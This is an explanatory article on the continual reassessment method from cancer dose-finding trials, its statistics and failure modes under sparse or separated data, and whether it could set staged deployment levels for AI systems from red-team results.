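# The continual reassessment method and AI deployment: dose-finding, separation and small red-team samples

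## What would be the dose, the patient and the toxicity in a test of an AI system?

The continual reassessment method (CRM) is a statistical design for early cancer trials, which give a new drug to people for the first time to find out how much they can tolerate. After each patient or small group, the investigators re-estimate how the risk of a serious side effect grows with the dose. They then give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a rate they chose in advance. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced the method in 1990.

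The continual reassessment method needs an ordered scale of levels, a yes-or-no result from each test, and a rate of harm that somebody is prepared to accept, none of which is specific to medicine. An AI developer who widens access to a model step by step, and has testers look for harmful behaviour at each step, seems to have most of these already. So the method looks like a candidate for deciding how widely to deploy an AI system.

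### The cancer trial

A phase 1 trial is the first of the usual three phases of testing in people. Its purpose is to find a dose for the later phases, as O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) explain in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*. The participants have historically been patients with advanced cancers and no standard treatment left to try, according to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*.

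For each patient, the investigators record whether a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) occurred, meaning a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose. They define what counts as a DLT before collecting data, usually with a standard scale that runs from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death). Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, give grade 3 as the usual threshold. The record is therefore crude, because a grade 3 reaction and a death each count as one DLT and a grade 2 reaction is not counted.

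The argument that risk rises with dose assumes that each patient has a threshold, a dose at and above which the side effect appears and below which it does not. Thresholds differ between patients, and the share of patients whose threshold lies at or below a given dose cannot fall as the dose rises. The dose-toxicity curve plots this share against dose. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, draw the curve for three patients. It climbs in three steps of one third each, and with more patients the steps shrink until the line looks smooth. The assumption that the curve rises is reasonable for drugs that kill cells, but O'Quigley and Zohar note that it may need questioning for immune therapies.

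In the CRM, the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the available dose whose DLT rate is closest to the target rate. Common targets are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33, so investigators are looking for a dose that seriously harms about one patient in four. They accept this because doctors expect the benefit of a cell-killing drug to rise with the dose, as its toxicity does. A dose that causes no side effects would probably do nothing to the tumour either, which is also a bad outcome for people with no other treatment left.

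This reasoning is less widely accepted in oncology than it was. The US Food and Drug Administration started Project Optimus in 2021 to change how developers choose cancer doses, partly because higher doses of newer targeted drugs are not always better. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting shift from the MTD towards an "optimal dose" that weighs benefit against harm. The basic form of the CRM accounts only for harm.

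At the start of a trial, nobody knows where the curve lies in humans. Investigators therefore treat a few patients at the lowest dose and wait a set period to see whether DLTs appear before giving the next few patients more. In 95.9% of the papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, the trial started at the lowest dose. But if the MTD is far above the starting dose, many participants will have received too little of the drug to help them.

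The traditional rule for dose escalation is the "3+3" design, which the CRM was meant to replace. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a DLT, the next three receive the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and escalation resumes only if none of them has a DLT. Escalation stops if two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, and the MTD is the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had a DLT.

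The rule needs no computer, but it does have statistical behaviour, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) works out. If the true DLT rate at the current dose is *p*, the chance of moving up is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a DLT. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three do. At a DLT rate of 10% the formula gives a 91% chance of moving up, and at 30% it gives 49%. Even at a DLT rate of 50%, the trial moves up about one time in six. These figures follow from the rule, and nobody chose them as goals. In the paper's words, the rule "does not say exactly what statistical question it is optimizing".

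O'Quigley and Zohar instead criticise the 3+3 design as "memoryless", because each decision depends only on the patients at the current dose. They reanalysed a trial of the drug lurtotecan, which had 20 patients and six doses. The 3+3 design and the CRM picked the same dose, the fourth, but the actual trial had given that dose to 30% of its patients, and by their estimate the CRM would have given it to 49%. That estimate deserves some caution, because it was reconstructed after the fact and O'Quigley is one of the CRM's inventors, but the complaint that the 3+3 design ignores results from other doses does not depend on it.

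Accounts differ somewhat on how far practice has followed the statisticians. *TWICEBEE* (2026), a paper proposing a newer design, describes the field as moving away from 3+3 over the past decade, but the counts suggest that the move has been slow. Li and colleagues looked at 256 oncology trials published from 2020 to 2022 and found that about 74% used 3+3, down from 88% in an earlier review, while about 10% used model-based designs such as the CRM. Model-based designs are much more prominent in the methodological literature, where they make up more than 60% of the new designs that Riviere and colleagues catalogued.

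### The AI test

Red teams deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour from a model, often by searching for inputs that induce it, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines red-teaming more broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", including unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. Under either definition, the tester is trying to make the model misbehave, whereas a patient in a drug trial is not trying to have a toxic reaction. The share of red-team attempts that succeed is therefore a different quantity from the share of ordinary uses that end in harm.

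Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps and using what happens at one step to decide about the next. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes a version in which the developer gradually increases a model's exposure to the outside world as evidence about its safety accumulates, and can adjust or end the deployment at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer should watch for unexpected uses and study possible harms during this process. The steps can differ in who has access, what the system is able to do, or how much it may do before a person reviews it.

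The table below matches the parts of a dose-finding trial to those of an AI test. Its right-hand column describes an invented case, a software agent that works on a company's code.

| Cancer trial | AI test | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Deployment level | Level 1: the agent reads code. Level 2: it edits code with approval. Level 3: it edits code alone. Level 4: it works on live systems. |
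| Patient | Test attempt | One red-team session |
| DLT | Harm event | The agent deletes or leaks data outside its task |
| Target rate | Tolerated harm rate | One session in 100 |
| Recommended dose (the MTD) | Permitted level | Level 3, if its estimated harm rate is the closest to one in 100 |

Filling in the table requires decisions that are largely settled by custom in drug trials. A patient is a natural unit, but a "test attempt" could be a single prompt, a session or a whole campaign by a skilled team, and the same model would show a different harm rate under each definition. Whether deployment levels can be ordered by risk, as doses can, is a separate question, and the answer is far from obvious.

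The tolerated harm rate is the most awkward entry. Oncologists have argued about their targets for decades and settled on a narrow range, but AI developers have mostly not named a number. Several developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the safeguards they will apply once a model reaches a given level of danger. Bengio and colleagues observe that these frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's framework, for instance, defines its "High" tier in words, as capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The CRM needs a number, so anyone using it would first have to decide how many harm events in a hundred, or in a million, are acceptable.

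### Choosing a level and fitting a curve

Two questions run through the comparison, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

- **Can the procedure choose a level?** Given ordered levels, yes-or-no results and a target, the climb should settle on the right level without causing much harm on the way.
- **Can anyone estimate the curve from very few harms?** Red-team results might contain two harm events, or one, or none, and a fitted curve has to get its shape from somewhere.

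Choosing a level and fitting a curve are distinct questions. A procedure can choose levels without fitting any curve, as the 3+3 design does, and a statistician can fit a curve to old data with no decision to make. The likelihood version of the CRM uses the fitted curve to choose the level. After every result, it finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the parameter value under which the observed results would have been most probable. It then calculates the harm rate at each level from the fitted curve and assigns the next patient to the level whose rate is closest to the target. The decision has no other input, so if the fit fails or gives an absurd answer, the choice of level does too.

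O'Quigley and Conaway state that the likelihood version cannot begin until there has been at least one toxicity and one non-toxicity. Before then, the estimated rates are zero, one or undefined, depending on the model, so the investigators have to raise the dose by some other rule until the first DLT. The original 1990 version avoids this wait by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameter that the investigators specify before seeing data, but its first decisions depend largely on that prior.

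In a cancer trial, the wait for a DLT tends to be short once the dose is near the target. If a dose causes a DLT in one patient in four, the chance of seeing none in ten patients is only about 6%. But an AI system that does harm in one attempt in a thousand has a 99% chance of completing ten attempts without harm.

Oncology trials often produce few harms too. In 99% of the trials in the review by Li and colleagues, at most ten patients had a DLT, and 48% of the dose-escalation trials ended without reaching an MTD. Sparse data is therefore a long-standing problem in the CRM's own field, and it would be worse in an AI test.

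### Has anyone tried it?

Nobody appears to have run the CRM, or any other dose-finding design, on an AI system. Searches of arXiv and the wider web in December 2026 found no published case, but a handful of searches can miss a paper, and a developer could have tried the method internally without telling anyone.

Earlier papers have made the general comparison with drug trials. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) maps the stages of clinical testing onto the development of AI tools for cybersecurity. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that drug-approval procedures cannot carry over directly to autonomous systems, but are an "existence proof" that certification in stages can work. For language-model features in clinical and research software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria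 that the developer sets beforehand. All three borrow the idea of going in stages, and a rule that computes the next stage from the results so far would go further.

The nearest thing to such a rule comes from ordinary software. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) studies phased releases, in which a company gives a new version to a growing share of its users and compares them with users of the old one. The company sets a limit on the total damage it will accept and a small acceptable probability of exceeding that limit. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to calculate the largest group of users that keeps the risk within that probability.

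Like the CRM, this algorithm is sequential and ties each step to a stated tolerance for harm. But the product is the same at every stage and only the number of people exposed to it changes, so there is no curve linking a level to a probability of harm. The algorithm also measures damage as a running total on some business measure, whereas the CRM would count harm events. A developer could use it to decide how many people should get the coding agent next week, but not whether the agent should be allowed to touch live systems.

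Researchers have also begun using AI models to choose designs for cancer trials. In *TrialDesignBench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, to recommend a type of design for each of 617 oncology trials. When given only basic facts about the trial, the models agreed with the expert-validated answer 44% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 87% when the researchers supplied the experts' decision tree and the inferred facts it depends on.

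Nobody has tried the CRM on an AI system, but not for lack of software. Brock's *escalation*, a package for the statistical language R, implements the CRM. The user must supply at least a target rate and an initial guess of the harm probability at each level. A red team could enter its results today and get a recommended level.

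## How does the continual reassessment method choose the next level?

Before a CRM trial starts, the investigators choose a target rate and guess the harm probability at each level. The guesses make up the skeleton, and they must rise from one level to the next. The method turns them into an adjustable curve by raising every guess to the same power *a*:

harm probability at level *i* = αᵢᵃ

Here αᵢ is the skeleton value at level *i*, and *a* is a positive number that depends on the results. If *a* is 1, the curve is the skeleton itself. Since skeleton values lie between 0 and 1, a value of *a* above 1 lowers all the probabilities and a value below 1 raises them. A skeleton value of 0.20 becomes 0.04 when *a* is 2, and about 0.45 when *a* is 0.5.

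With only one adjustable number, the curve can move up or down but cannot change its shape freely. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher defended this in the original paper, *Continual reassessment method* (1990), arguing that the shape of the whole curve is of little interest in such a trial, so the model only has to be roughly right near the dose with the target rate.

The skeleton also matters less than it seems to. Wages, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Obtaining the Optimal Dose in Alcohol Dependence Studies*, point out that a skeleton of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives the same trial as its squares, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. The fitted power is half as large with the second skeleton, so the harm estimates are the same. This holds when the data alone determine *a*. The skeleton then sets the relative spacing of the levels, and the results set the curve's height.

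### From the results to the next level

After each patient, the statistician finds the maximum-likelihood estimate of *a*. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if patient *j* had a DLT and 0 if not, and let *p*ⱼ be the model's harm probability at the level that patient received. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(*a*) = Σⱼ [ *y*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ + (1 − *y*ⱼ) log(1 − *p*ⱼ) ].

Each DLT contributes log *p*ⱼ, which favours a high curve, and each patient without a DLT contributes log(1 − *p*ⱼ), which favours a low one. The value that maximises the sum is the estimate, written *â*. Raising each skeleton value to the power *â* gives an estimated harm rate R̂ᵢ for every level, including levels that nobody has tried. With θ as the target rate, the next patient receives

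the level *i* for which |R̂ᵢ − θ| is smallest.

The same calculation after the last patient gives the recommended MTD. A more cautious rule picks the level whose estimated toxicity risk is closest to the target without exceeding it. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) write in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* that this rule exposes fewer patients to overdoses but may slow dose escalation.

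Without a curve, a trial that estimates each level's harm rate mostly from its own patients can get stuck below the MTD. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) gives an example in which the target is 0.20 and patients enter in pairs. The first pair has no DLT at level 1, and one of the second pair has a DLT at level 2. The estimate at level 2 is then 0.50, so the trial returns to level 1. Clean results at level 1 cannot lower the estimate at level 2, so the trial never goes back up. If level 2 is the true MTD, with a harm rate of 0.20, the chance of getting stuck below it is at least 36%. A one-parameter curve avoids this because clean results at level 1 also lower the estimate at level 2.

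### Starting from a prior or from a rule

The original CRM is Bayesian. After each result, it updates its prior on *a* and estimates the harm rates from the updated distribution, the posterior. Because it starts with a prior, it can choose a level for the first patient, normally the one whose skeleton value is closest to the target. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher suggested an exponential prior with a mean of 1, which centres the starting curve on the skeleton. They thought it satisfactory for simple trials with up to six doses. O'Quigley and Conaway warn that in other set-ups the method's behaviour under this prior "can be alarming".

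Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial that shows how quickly a Bayesian CRM can escalate. The trial had five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg/m² a day, and a target DLT rate of 33%. The investigators used an exponential prior with a logistic curve instead of the power model. After three patients had no DLT at the lowest dose, the method selected the highest dose, which was twelve times as large. The investigators refused and gave 3 mg/m². The trial later settled at 5 mg/m², where four of twelve patients had DLTs.

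The prior can also keep a trial away from the right level for a long time. In *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Oron and Hoff (2018) simulated trials of 32 patients in which the highest of six levels was the MTD. They kept the skeleton fixed and changed only the prior. The trials chose the correct level 41% of the time when the prior gave that level a 15% chance of being the MTD, and 7% of the time when the prior gave it a 0.2% chance.

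O'Quigley and Shen introduced the likelihood version in 1996. It needs at least one patient with a DLT and one without, which is called the heterogeneity requirement, so the trial has two stages. In the first, a simple rule chooses the doses. In the version that Wages and colleagues describe, patients enter in threes and the dose goes up whenever none of the three has a DLT. Once the requirement is met, the second stage begins and the model chooses the doses, using all the results so far, including those from the first stage.

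The first stage can use the severity of side effects as well as the yes-or-no record. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a rule that grades side effects from 0 (none) to 4 (a DLT) and starts with one patient per level. The dose rises as long as the average grade at the current level is below 2, so a moderate reaction slows the increase before any DLT has occurred. A red team could grade near misses in the same way, although the second-stage model would still require an actual harm event.

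Wheeler and colleagues also describe a real two-stage trial of the drug rViscumin, with a target of 20%. The first ten patients received ten successively higher doses, from 10 to 3,200 ng/kg, without even a moderate side effect. Patient 11 had a DLT at 4,000 ng/kg, which started the second, model-based stage. After patient 26 had a DLT at 4,800 ng/kg, the safety committee reviewed patient 11's reaction and reclassified it as a non-DLT because it had resolved on the day it occurred. This removed the event that had started the second stage. The next patient received 5,600 ng/kg.

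That dose became the recommended MTD after 37 patients, with an estimated DLT rate of 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.44. The final record contained three DLTs, none at 5,600 ng/kg. The estimate for that dose came from a curve fitted to the results at every dose, including the DLTs at 4,800 and 6,400 ng/kg. Because there were so few DLTs, reclassifying one changed the fit noticeably.

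### A trial with sixteen patients

O'Quigley and Shen illustrated the likelihood version with a simulated trial, which also appears in Wages and colleagues and in O'Quigley and Conaway. The trial has six levels and a target harm rate of 0.20. The skeleton is 0.04, 0.07, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70, so the initial guess for the MTD is level 3. This guess is wrong, because the true harm rate is 0.22 at level 2 and 0.45 at level 3.

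The first stage treats patients in threes. Nobody has a DLT among three patients at level 1 or three at level 2, but two of the three at level 3 do. The model can now be fitted to nine results:

ℓ(*a*) = 3 log(1 − 0.04ᵃ) + 3 log(1 − 0.07ᵃ) + 2 log(0.20ᵃ) + log(1 − 0.20ᵃ).

The maximum is at *a* = 0.715. Two-thirds of the patients at level 3 had a DLT, but the fitted rate there is only 0.316, because none of the six patients at lower levels had one, which pulls the whole curve down. The fitted rate at level 2 is 0.149, which is closer to 0.20, so patient 10 receives level 2.

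Patient 10 has no DLT, and the estimate of *a* rises to 0.759. Level 2 is still narrowly the closest to the target, at 0.133 against 0.295 for level 3. If patient 11 had also avoided a DLT, *a* would have risen to about 0.80 and the trial would have returned to level 3. But all the remaining patients received level 2, so patient 11 must have had a DLT. The final estimate at level 2 is 0.212, which fits two DLTs among the last seven patients.

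The table compares the fitted curve with the true rates. The last column follows from the final estimate at level 2.

| Level | Skeleton | True rate | Fit after 9 patients | Fit after 10 | Fit after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
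| 6 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

By the end, the curve is almost exactly right at level 2 and five times too high at level 1. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher would have accepted the error at level 1, since the trial only had to find the MTD. But the rate at level 2 is still uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39, so the results fit a dose that harms one patient in fourteen about as well as one that harms two in five.

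### What more patients would settle

In a long enough CRM trial, the assignments generally settle at one level. In 1996, Shen and O'Quigley gave a condition that guarantees this level is the MTD. For each level, there is a power *a* that makes the curve pass through the true harm rate there. These powers would all be the same if the skeleton had the right shape. The condition allows them to differ, as long as each one gives a curve on which the MTD is the level closest to the target.

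The condition is strict, and the sixteen-patient example does not meet it. Level 2 is closest to the target when *a* lies between about 0.55 and 0.79. The true rate at level 2 corresponds to a power of 0.57, which is inside that range, but the true rates at levels 1 and 3 correspond to 1.09 and 0.50, which are outside it. The example still ended at the right level because the condition is sufficient for success but not necessary. Oron and Hoff report that most of the randomly generated curves in an earlier study of theirs also failed the condition. They also cite a proof by Azriel and colleagues that no design of this type can guarantee reaching the MTD on every possible curve.

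Cheung describes a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet: the harm rate of the final level must eventually fall within an "indifference interval" around the target. With a target of 0.20 and a margin of 0.06, any level with a true rate between 0.14 and 0.26 would be acceptable. Statisticians can choose a skeleton to give whatever margin they want, but this guarantee also concerns very long trials. The error in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many. Most phase 1 trials have between 10 and 40 patients.

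Settling on one level also limits what the trial can estimate. Once all new patients receive the same level, their results improve the estimate of the harm rate there but add no information about the slope of the curve. Suppose a trial has settled at a level with a harm rate of 0.20, and the statistician fits a logistic curve with a height and a slope parameter. A gentle curve through that point could put the next level's harm rate at 0.29 and a steep one could put it at 0.97, and both would fit the results at the settled level equally well.

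For this reason, O'Quigley and Conaway argue that a CRM trial in a single group of patients can support only one parameter. A likelihood fit with two parameters may be unstable or fail. A Bayesian fit may work at first, while the prior constrains the slope, but become erratic as data accumulate and the prior loses its influence. One solution they suggest is to assign patients at random to the two levels on either side of the target. The trial then keeps collecting data at both levels and can estimate two rates, but it no longer gives every patient the level that currently looks best.

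A developer who wants to know how dangerous the next stage of deployment would be can always get an estimate from a one-parameter model. But once the trial has settled on a stage, the estimated difference in risk between that stage and the next comes mostly from the skeleton, the set of risks guessed for each stage before the trial began.

### Comparisons with the 3+3 design

In simulations, the CRM usually finds the MTD more often than 3+3 does. Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008), in *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3*, simulated 1,000 trials for each of eight scenarios, with five or eight levels and a target toxicity rate of 0.25. With 20 patients per trial, the CRM chose the correct level in 43% to 67% of trials in seven scenarios, compared with 23% to 41% for 3+3. In the other scenario, two neighbouring levels had toxicity rates of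 0.24 and 0.28, and both designs chose the correct level in only about a fifth of trials.

The CRM also treated more patients at the MTD than 3+3 did (55% against 16% in the CRM's best scenario), but it caused somewhat more harm. When the MTD was the second-lowest of eight levels, the median number of DLTs was six with the CRM and three with 3+3. Twenty patients were too few to estimate the harm rate at the chosen level precisely, and Iasonos and colleagues concluded that doing so with eight levels would take almost twice as many.

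*Assessment of various continual reassessment method models for dose-escalation phase 1 oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2021) compared six skeletons on eight dose-toxicity curves, four of them based on real trials. Averaged over the curves, the CRM chose the right dose in 54% to 64% of trials, depending on the skeleton, compared with 50% for the 3+3 design. The CRM chose too low a dose less often than 3+3 (11% to 19% of trials, compared with 37%) but too high a dose more often (14% to 31%, compared with 5%).

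In cancer medicine that can be a good trade-off, since an underdose may deprive patients of the benefit. It looks less attractive for AI deployment, where choosing too high a level would give a system more access or autonomy than the target allows. The cautious allocation rule would reduce the problem but make the process somewhat slower.

The CRM's advantage over 3+3 also shrinks when there are few levels. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with three levels and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 design picked the right level 46% of the time on average, and the CRM did so between 36% and 49% of the time, depending on the prior and group size. An AI developer with three or four stages of access would be closer to this case than to the eight-level trials.

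Oron and Hoff think that outperforming 3+3 is weak evidence for the CRM. They compared the CRM with an "up-and-down" design, which raises the level after two consecutive patients without a DLT at the current level and lowers it after any DLT. This design doesn't need a dose-toxicity curve to choose the next level. In simulated trials of 25 patients with randomly generated dose-toxicity curves, the two designs chose the MTD about equally often. With seven levels, the CRM chose it 53% of the time and up-and-down 51%. With four levels, the CRM chose it 75% of the time and up-and-down 77%.

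The CRM and up-and-down designs differed more in how much they varied from one trial to the next. With seven levels, 43% of CRM trials gave at least half of the patients the MTD, compared with 12% of up-and-down trials. But 29% of CRM trials gave the MTD to fewer patients than an even split across the levels would have, compared with 14% of up-and-down trials. Oron and Hoff traced much of this variation to luck in the order of patients. When they reshuffled the same 32 simulated patients, the spread was nearly as large. Early results have a disproportionate influence because they determine the levels at which later patients are treated and later data are collected.

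### Safeguards

Trials usually add restrictions to the basic algorithm. The most common one forbids skipping untested levels when escalating. A trial by Mathew and colleagues, which Oron and Hoff recount, shows what can happen without it. The trial started at the third of six levels, where none of six patients had a DLT, and jumped to the sixth, where three of four did. It then went down to the fourth level, where five of six patients had DLTs, and back to the third, where three of six did. Half of the 22 patients had a DLT, though the target was 30%.

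Iasonos and colleagues ran the CRM with and without the restriction and found no meaningful loss of performance, so it seems to do little harm. The restriction is still in use. For example, in *A staggered seamless dose-optimization design for co-developing monotherapy and combination therapy* (2026), the CRM is the comparator for a newer design and escalates in groups of three without skipping levels.

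Another safeguard is what Cheung calls coherence, which means that the level should not rise immediately after a DLT or fall immediately after a patient without one. A Bayesian CRM is automatically coherent in many set-ups, but not if it starts far below the level that the prior favours. In a 15-level trial by Neuenschwander and colleagues, which Oron and Hoff also describe, the prior put the MTD at level 10 and the first patient started at level 1. After 16 patients without a DLT, the investigators moved from level 4 to level 7, and the next two patients both had DLTs. The method then selected level 9, because the 16 patients without DLTs and the optimistic prior outweighed the two DLTs. The investigators halted the trial, switched to a two-parameter Bayesian model with a heavier penalty for toxicity, and resumed at level 6. Two of the nine patients treated at that level had DLTs, and it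 became the recommended dose. So this trial did better with two parameters than O'Quigley and Conaway's argument would suggest, although it was short and the decision rule had also changed.

Investigators may stop a trial after a fixed number of consecutive patients at one level, or when there is at least a 90% chance that the next few patients would all receive the same level. These stopping rules assume that settling on one level is evidence that it is the MTD, but Oron and Hoff's simulations give little support for that. About half of their simulated CRM trials had assigned the same level five times in a row by the halfway point, and those that settled early were no more likely to have settled on the right level.

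A trial can also stop because even its lowest level is too toxic. Wheeler and colleagues suggest stopping when there is at least a 90% chance that the DLT rate at the lowest level exceeds the target. The investigators in the Viola trial, which studied a drug combination for relapsed leukaemia, planned to stop if there was more than a 72% chance that the DLT rate at the lowest level was at least 10% above the target.

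## Why does the maximum-likelihood fit break down when few trials show harm, or none?

The likelihood version of the CRM chooses each level from a maximum-likelihood estimate, but some sets of results have no such estimate. If none of a red team's attempts causes harm, even the one-parameter power model has no finite estimate, and its harm rates all go to zero. If some attempts cause harm, but only at the highest level tested, the power model still has a finite estimate, but a two-parameter curve becomes a step from 0% to 100%.

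### No harm events at all

Suppose a red team makes *n*ᵢ attempts at each level *i* and sees no harm. The log-likelihood of the power model then has no harm terms left:

ℓ(*a*) = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ log(1 − αᵢᵃ).

Skeleton values lie between 0 and 1, so αᵢᵃ shrinks towards zero as *a* grows, and every term in the sum rises. The log-likelihood approaches its upper limit of zero but never reaches it, so a larger value of *a* always fits better.

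The table shows this for 20 clean attempts at level A and no attempts at B or C. The skeleton values for A, B and C are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30.

| *a* | Rate at A | Rate at B | Rate at C | Probability of 20 clean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.25% | 9% | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.34% | 2.7% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.008% | 0.24% | 0.99999 |

The rates at B and C fall with the rate at A because one number controls all three. In the limit, the estimated risk is zero at every level, including untested levels.

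The estimate reaches this limit whether there is one clean attempt or 20,000, although 20,000 are much better evidence. The sample size does affect the largest harm rate still compatible with the results, but finding that rate takes a different calculation. If every attempt causes harm, the likelihood rises as *a* shrinks towards zero, and the estimated harm rate is 100% at every level.

If no trial shows harm, a maximum-likelihood fit of a two-parameter curve gives no estimate for the untested levels. Suppose levels A and B showed no harm, level C is untested, and the model makes the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a straight line across the three equally spaced levels. Maximizing the likelihood drives the log-odds at A and B to minus infinity. The log-odds at C equal twice the log-odds at B, minus the log-odds at A, so their limit depends on how fast each of those falls. The harm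 rate at C can therefore approach any value from 0% to 100%.

### Why one harm and one non-harm are enough for the power model

One harm and one non-harm are enough to give *a* a finite, positive estimate. A harm at a level with skeleton value α adds *a* log α to the log-likelihood. Since log α is negative, this term falls without limit as *a* grows. A non-harm adds log(1 − αᵃ), which falls without limit as *a* approaches zero. With both present, the log-likelihood falls at both ends and must have a maximum in between. This maximum is unique because the harm terms are linear in *a* and the non-harm terms always curve downwards.

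It does not matter at which levels the results occurred. O'Quigley and Conaway write the model in a form that helps to explain this:

log(−log *p*ᵢ) = log(−log αᵢ) + *b*, where *b* = log *a*.

On this scale, the skeleton fixes the distances between levels, and the single parameter *b* shifts every level by the same amount. The model has no parameter that can stretch those distances, so the curve cannot turn into a step.

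A finite estimate can still be poor if it rests on too few trials. Suppose a red team makes only two attempts, with no harm at level A and harm at level B. The power model with the skeleton above then has a finite maximum at *a* = 0.32, which gives estimated harm rates of 39% at A, 55% at B and 68% at C.

One-parameter models can also behave oddly. Chen, Mozgunov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Joint Models in Phase I Dose‐Finding Designs in Oncology*, examined a probit curve, which is S-shaped much like the logistic, with a fixed intercept and an adjustable slope. With the intercept at zero and a skeleton running from 0.25 to 0.65, the curve always passes through 50% between the third and fourth of five levels, so the estimates for the lower three levels stay below 50% and those for the upper two stay above it, whatever the results. When trials at the lower levels show no harm, the curve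 becomes steeper, which raises the estimated risk at the upper levels. Chen and colleagues found that a larger fixed intercept avoids the problem, though one that is too large can push all the estimates towards 100%.

### Separation in a two-parameter model

A two-parameter logistic curve has both a height and a slope:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*,

where *x* is the position of the level on the scale. The slope β₁ can grow without limit, and for some results the likelihood keeps improving as it does.

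Silvapulle worked out in 1981 when the maximum-likelihood fit breaks down, and Roediger (2020) restates the condition in *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words*. For a single scale of levels, a finite and unique estimate exists if and only if the tests covered at least two levels and some choice of positive weights for all the events makes the weighted average position of the harms equal that of the non-harms.

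In practice, this requires at least one trial without harm at a lower level than some trial with harm, and at least one trial with harm at a lower level than some trial without. The first condition is easy to meet if risk rises with the level. The second requires a surprise, such as harm at a level that looked safe or a trial without harm above a level where harm has already occurred.

Albert and Anderson distinguished three patterns in 1984. Chen and colleagues illustrate them with small tables for the first two levels of a trial. In the first table, a cut between the levels divides the harms perfectly from the non-harms, which is *complete separation*:

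| | Harms | Non-harms |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 0 |

The best-fitting curve is a step from 0% at level 1 to 100% at level 2. This step would predict every result correctly, so a steeper curve always fits better. The results do not show where between the two levels the step should be.

In *quasi-complete separation*, one level contains both harms and non-harms, every result below it is a non-harm, and every result above it is a harm. One of the two sides may be untested, as here:

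| | Harms | Non-harms |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 3 |

The step is now exactly at level 2, where the estimate equals the observed share, 50%. The estimate goes to 0% at level 1 and to 100% at any higher level.

With *overlap*, harms and non-harms are mixed along the scale:

| | Harms | Non-harms |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 3 |

Here a finite estimate exists. It happens to be a flat line at 50%, since the observed share is the same at both levels.

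*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that overlap is necessary and sufficient for a finite maximum in a much larger family of models, which includes logistic and probit curves. Overlap is necessary because, if the results are separated, the parameters can move in some direction that makes no observed result less probable and at least one more probable. Moving further in that direction always improves the fit, so no finite point can be the best. With overlap, every direction makes at least one observed result less probable. As the parameters move further, the probability of that result goes to zero and so does the likelihood, so the maximum must be at a finite point.

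The heterogeneity requirement is therefore weaker than overlap. In Roediger's catalogue of the smallest overlapping data sets, a model with only an intercept needs two results, a harm and a non-harm. A model with an intercept and one slope needs at least three, such as a harm at a level between those of two non-harms. Some sets need all four of their results to overlap, a harm and a non-harm at each of two levels.

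The sixteen-patient trial described earlier shows the difference between the two conditions. After nine patients, the only DLTs were in two of the three patients at level 3. That was enough to fit the power model, but the results were quasi-completely separated, so a two-parameter logistic curve would have gone to 0% at levels 1 and 2, 67% at level 3, and 100% at levels 4 to 6. Levels 1 and 2 would have been equally close to the 20% target, and the rule for choosing the next level would not have decided between them. Patient 11's DLT at level 2 then created overlap, because one patient at level 3 had not had a DLT.

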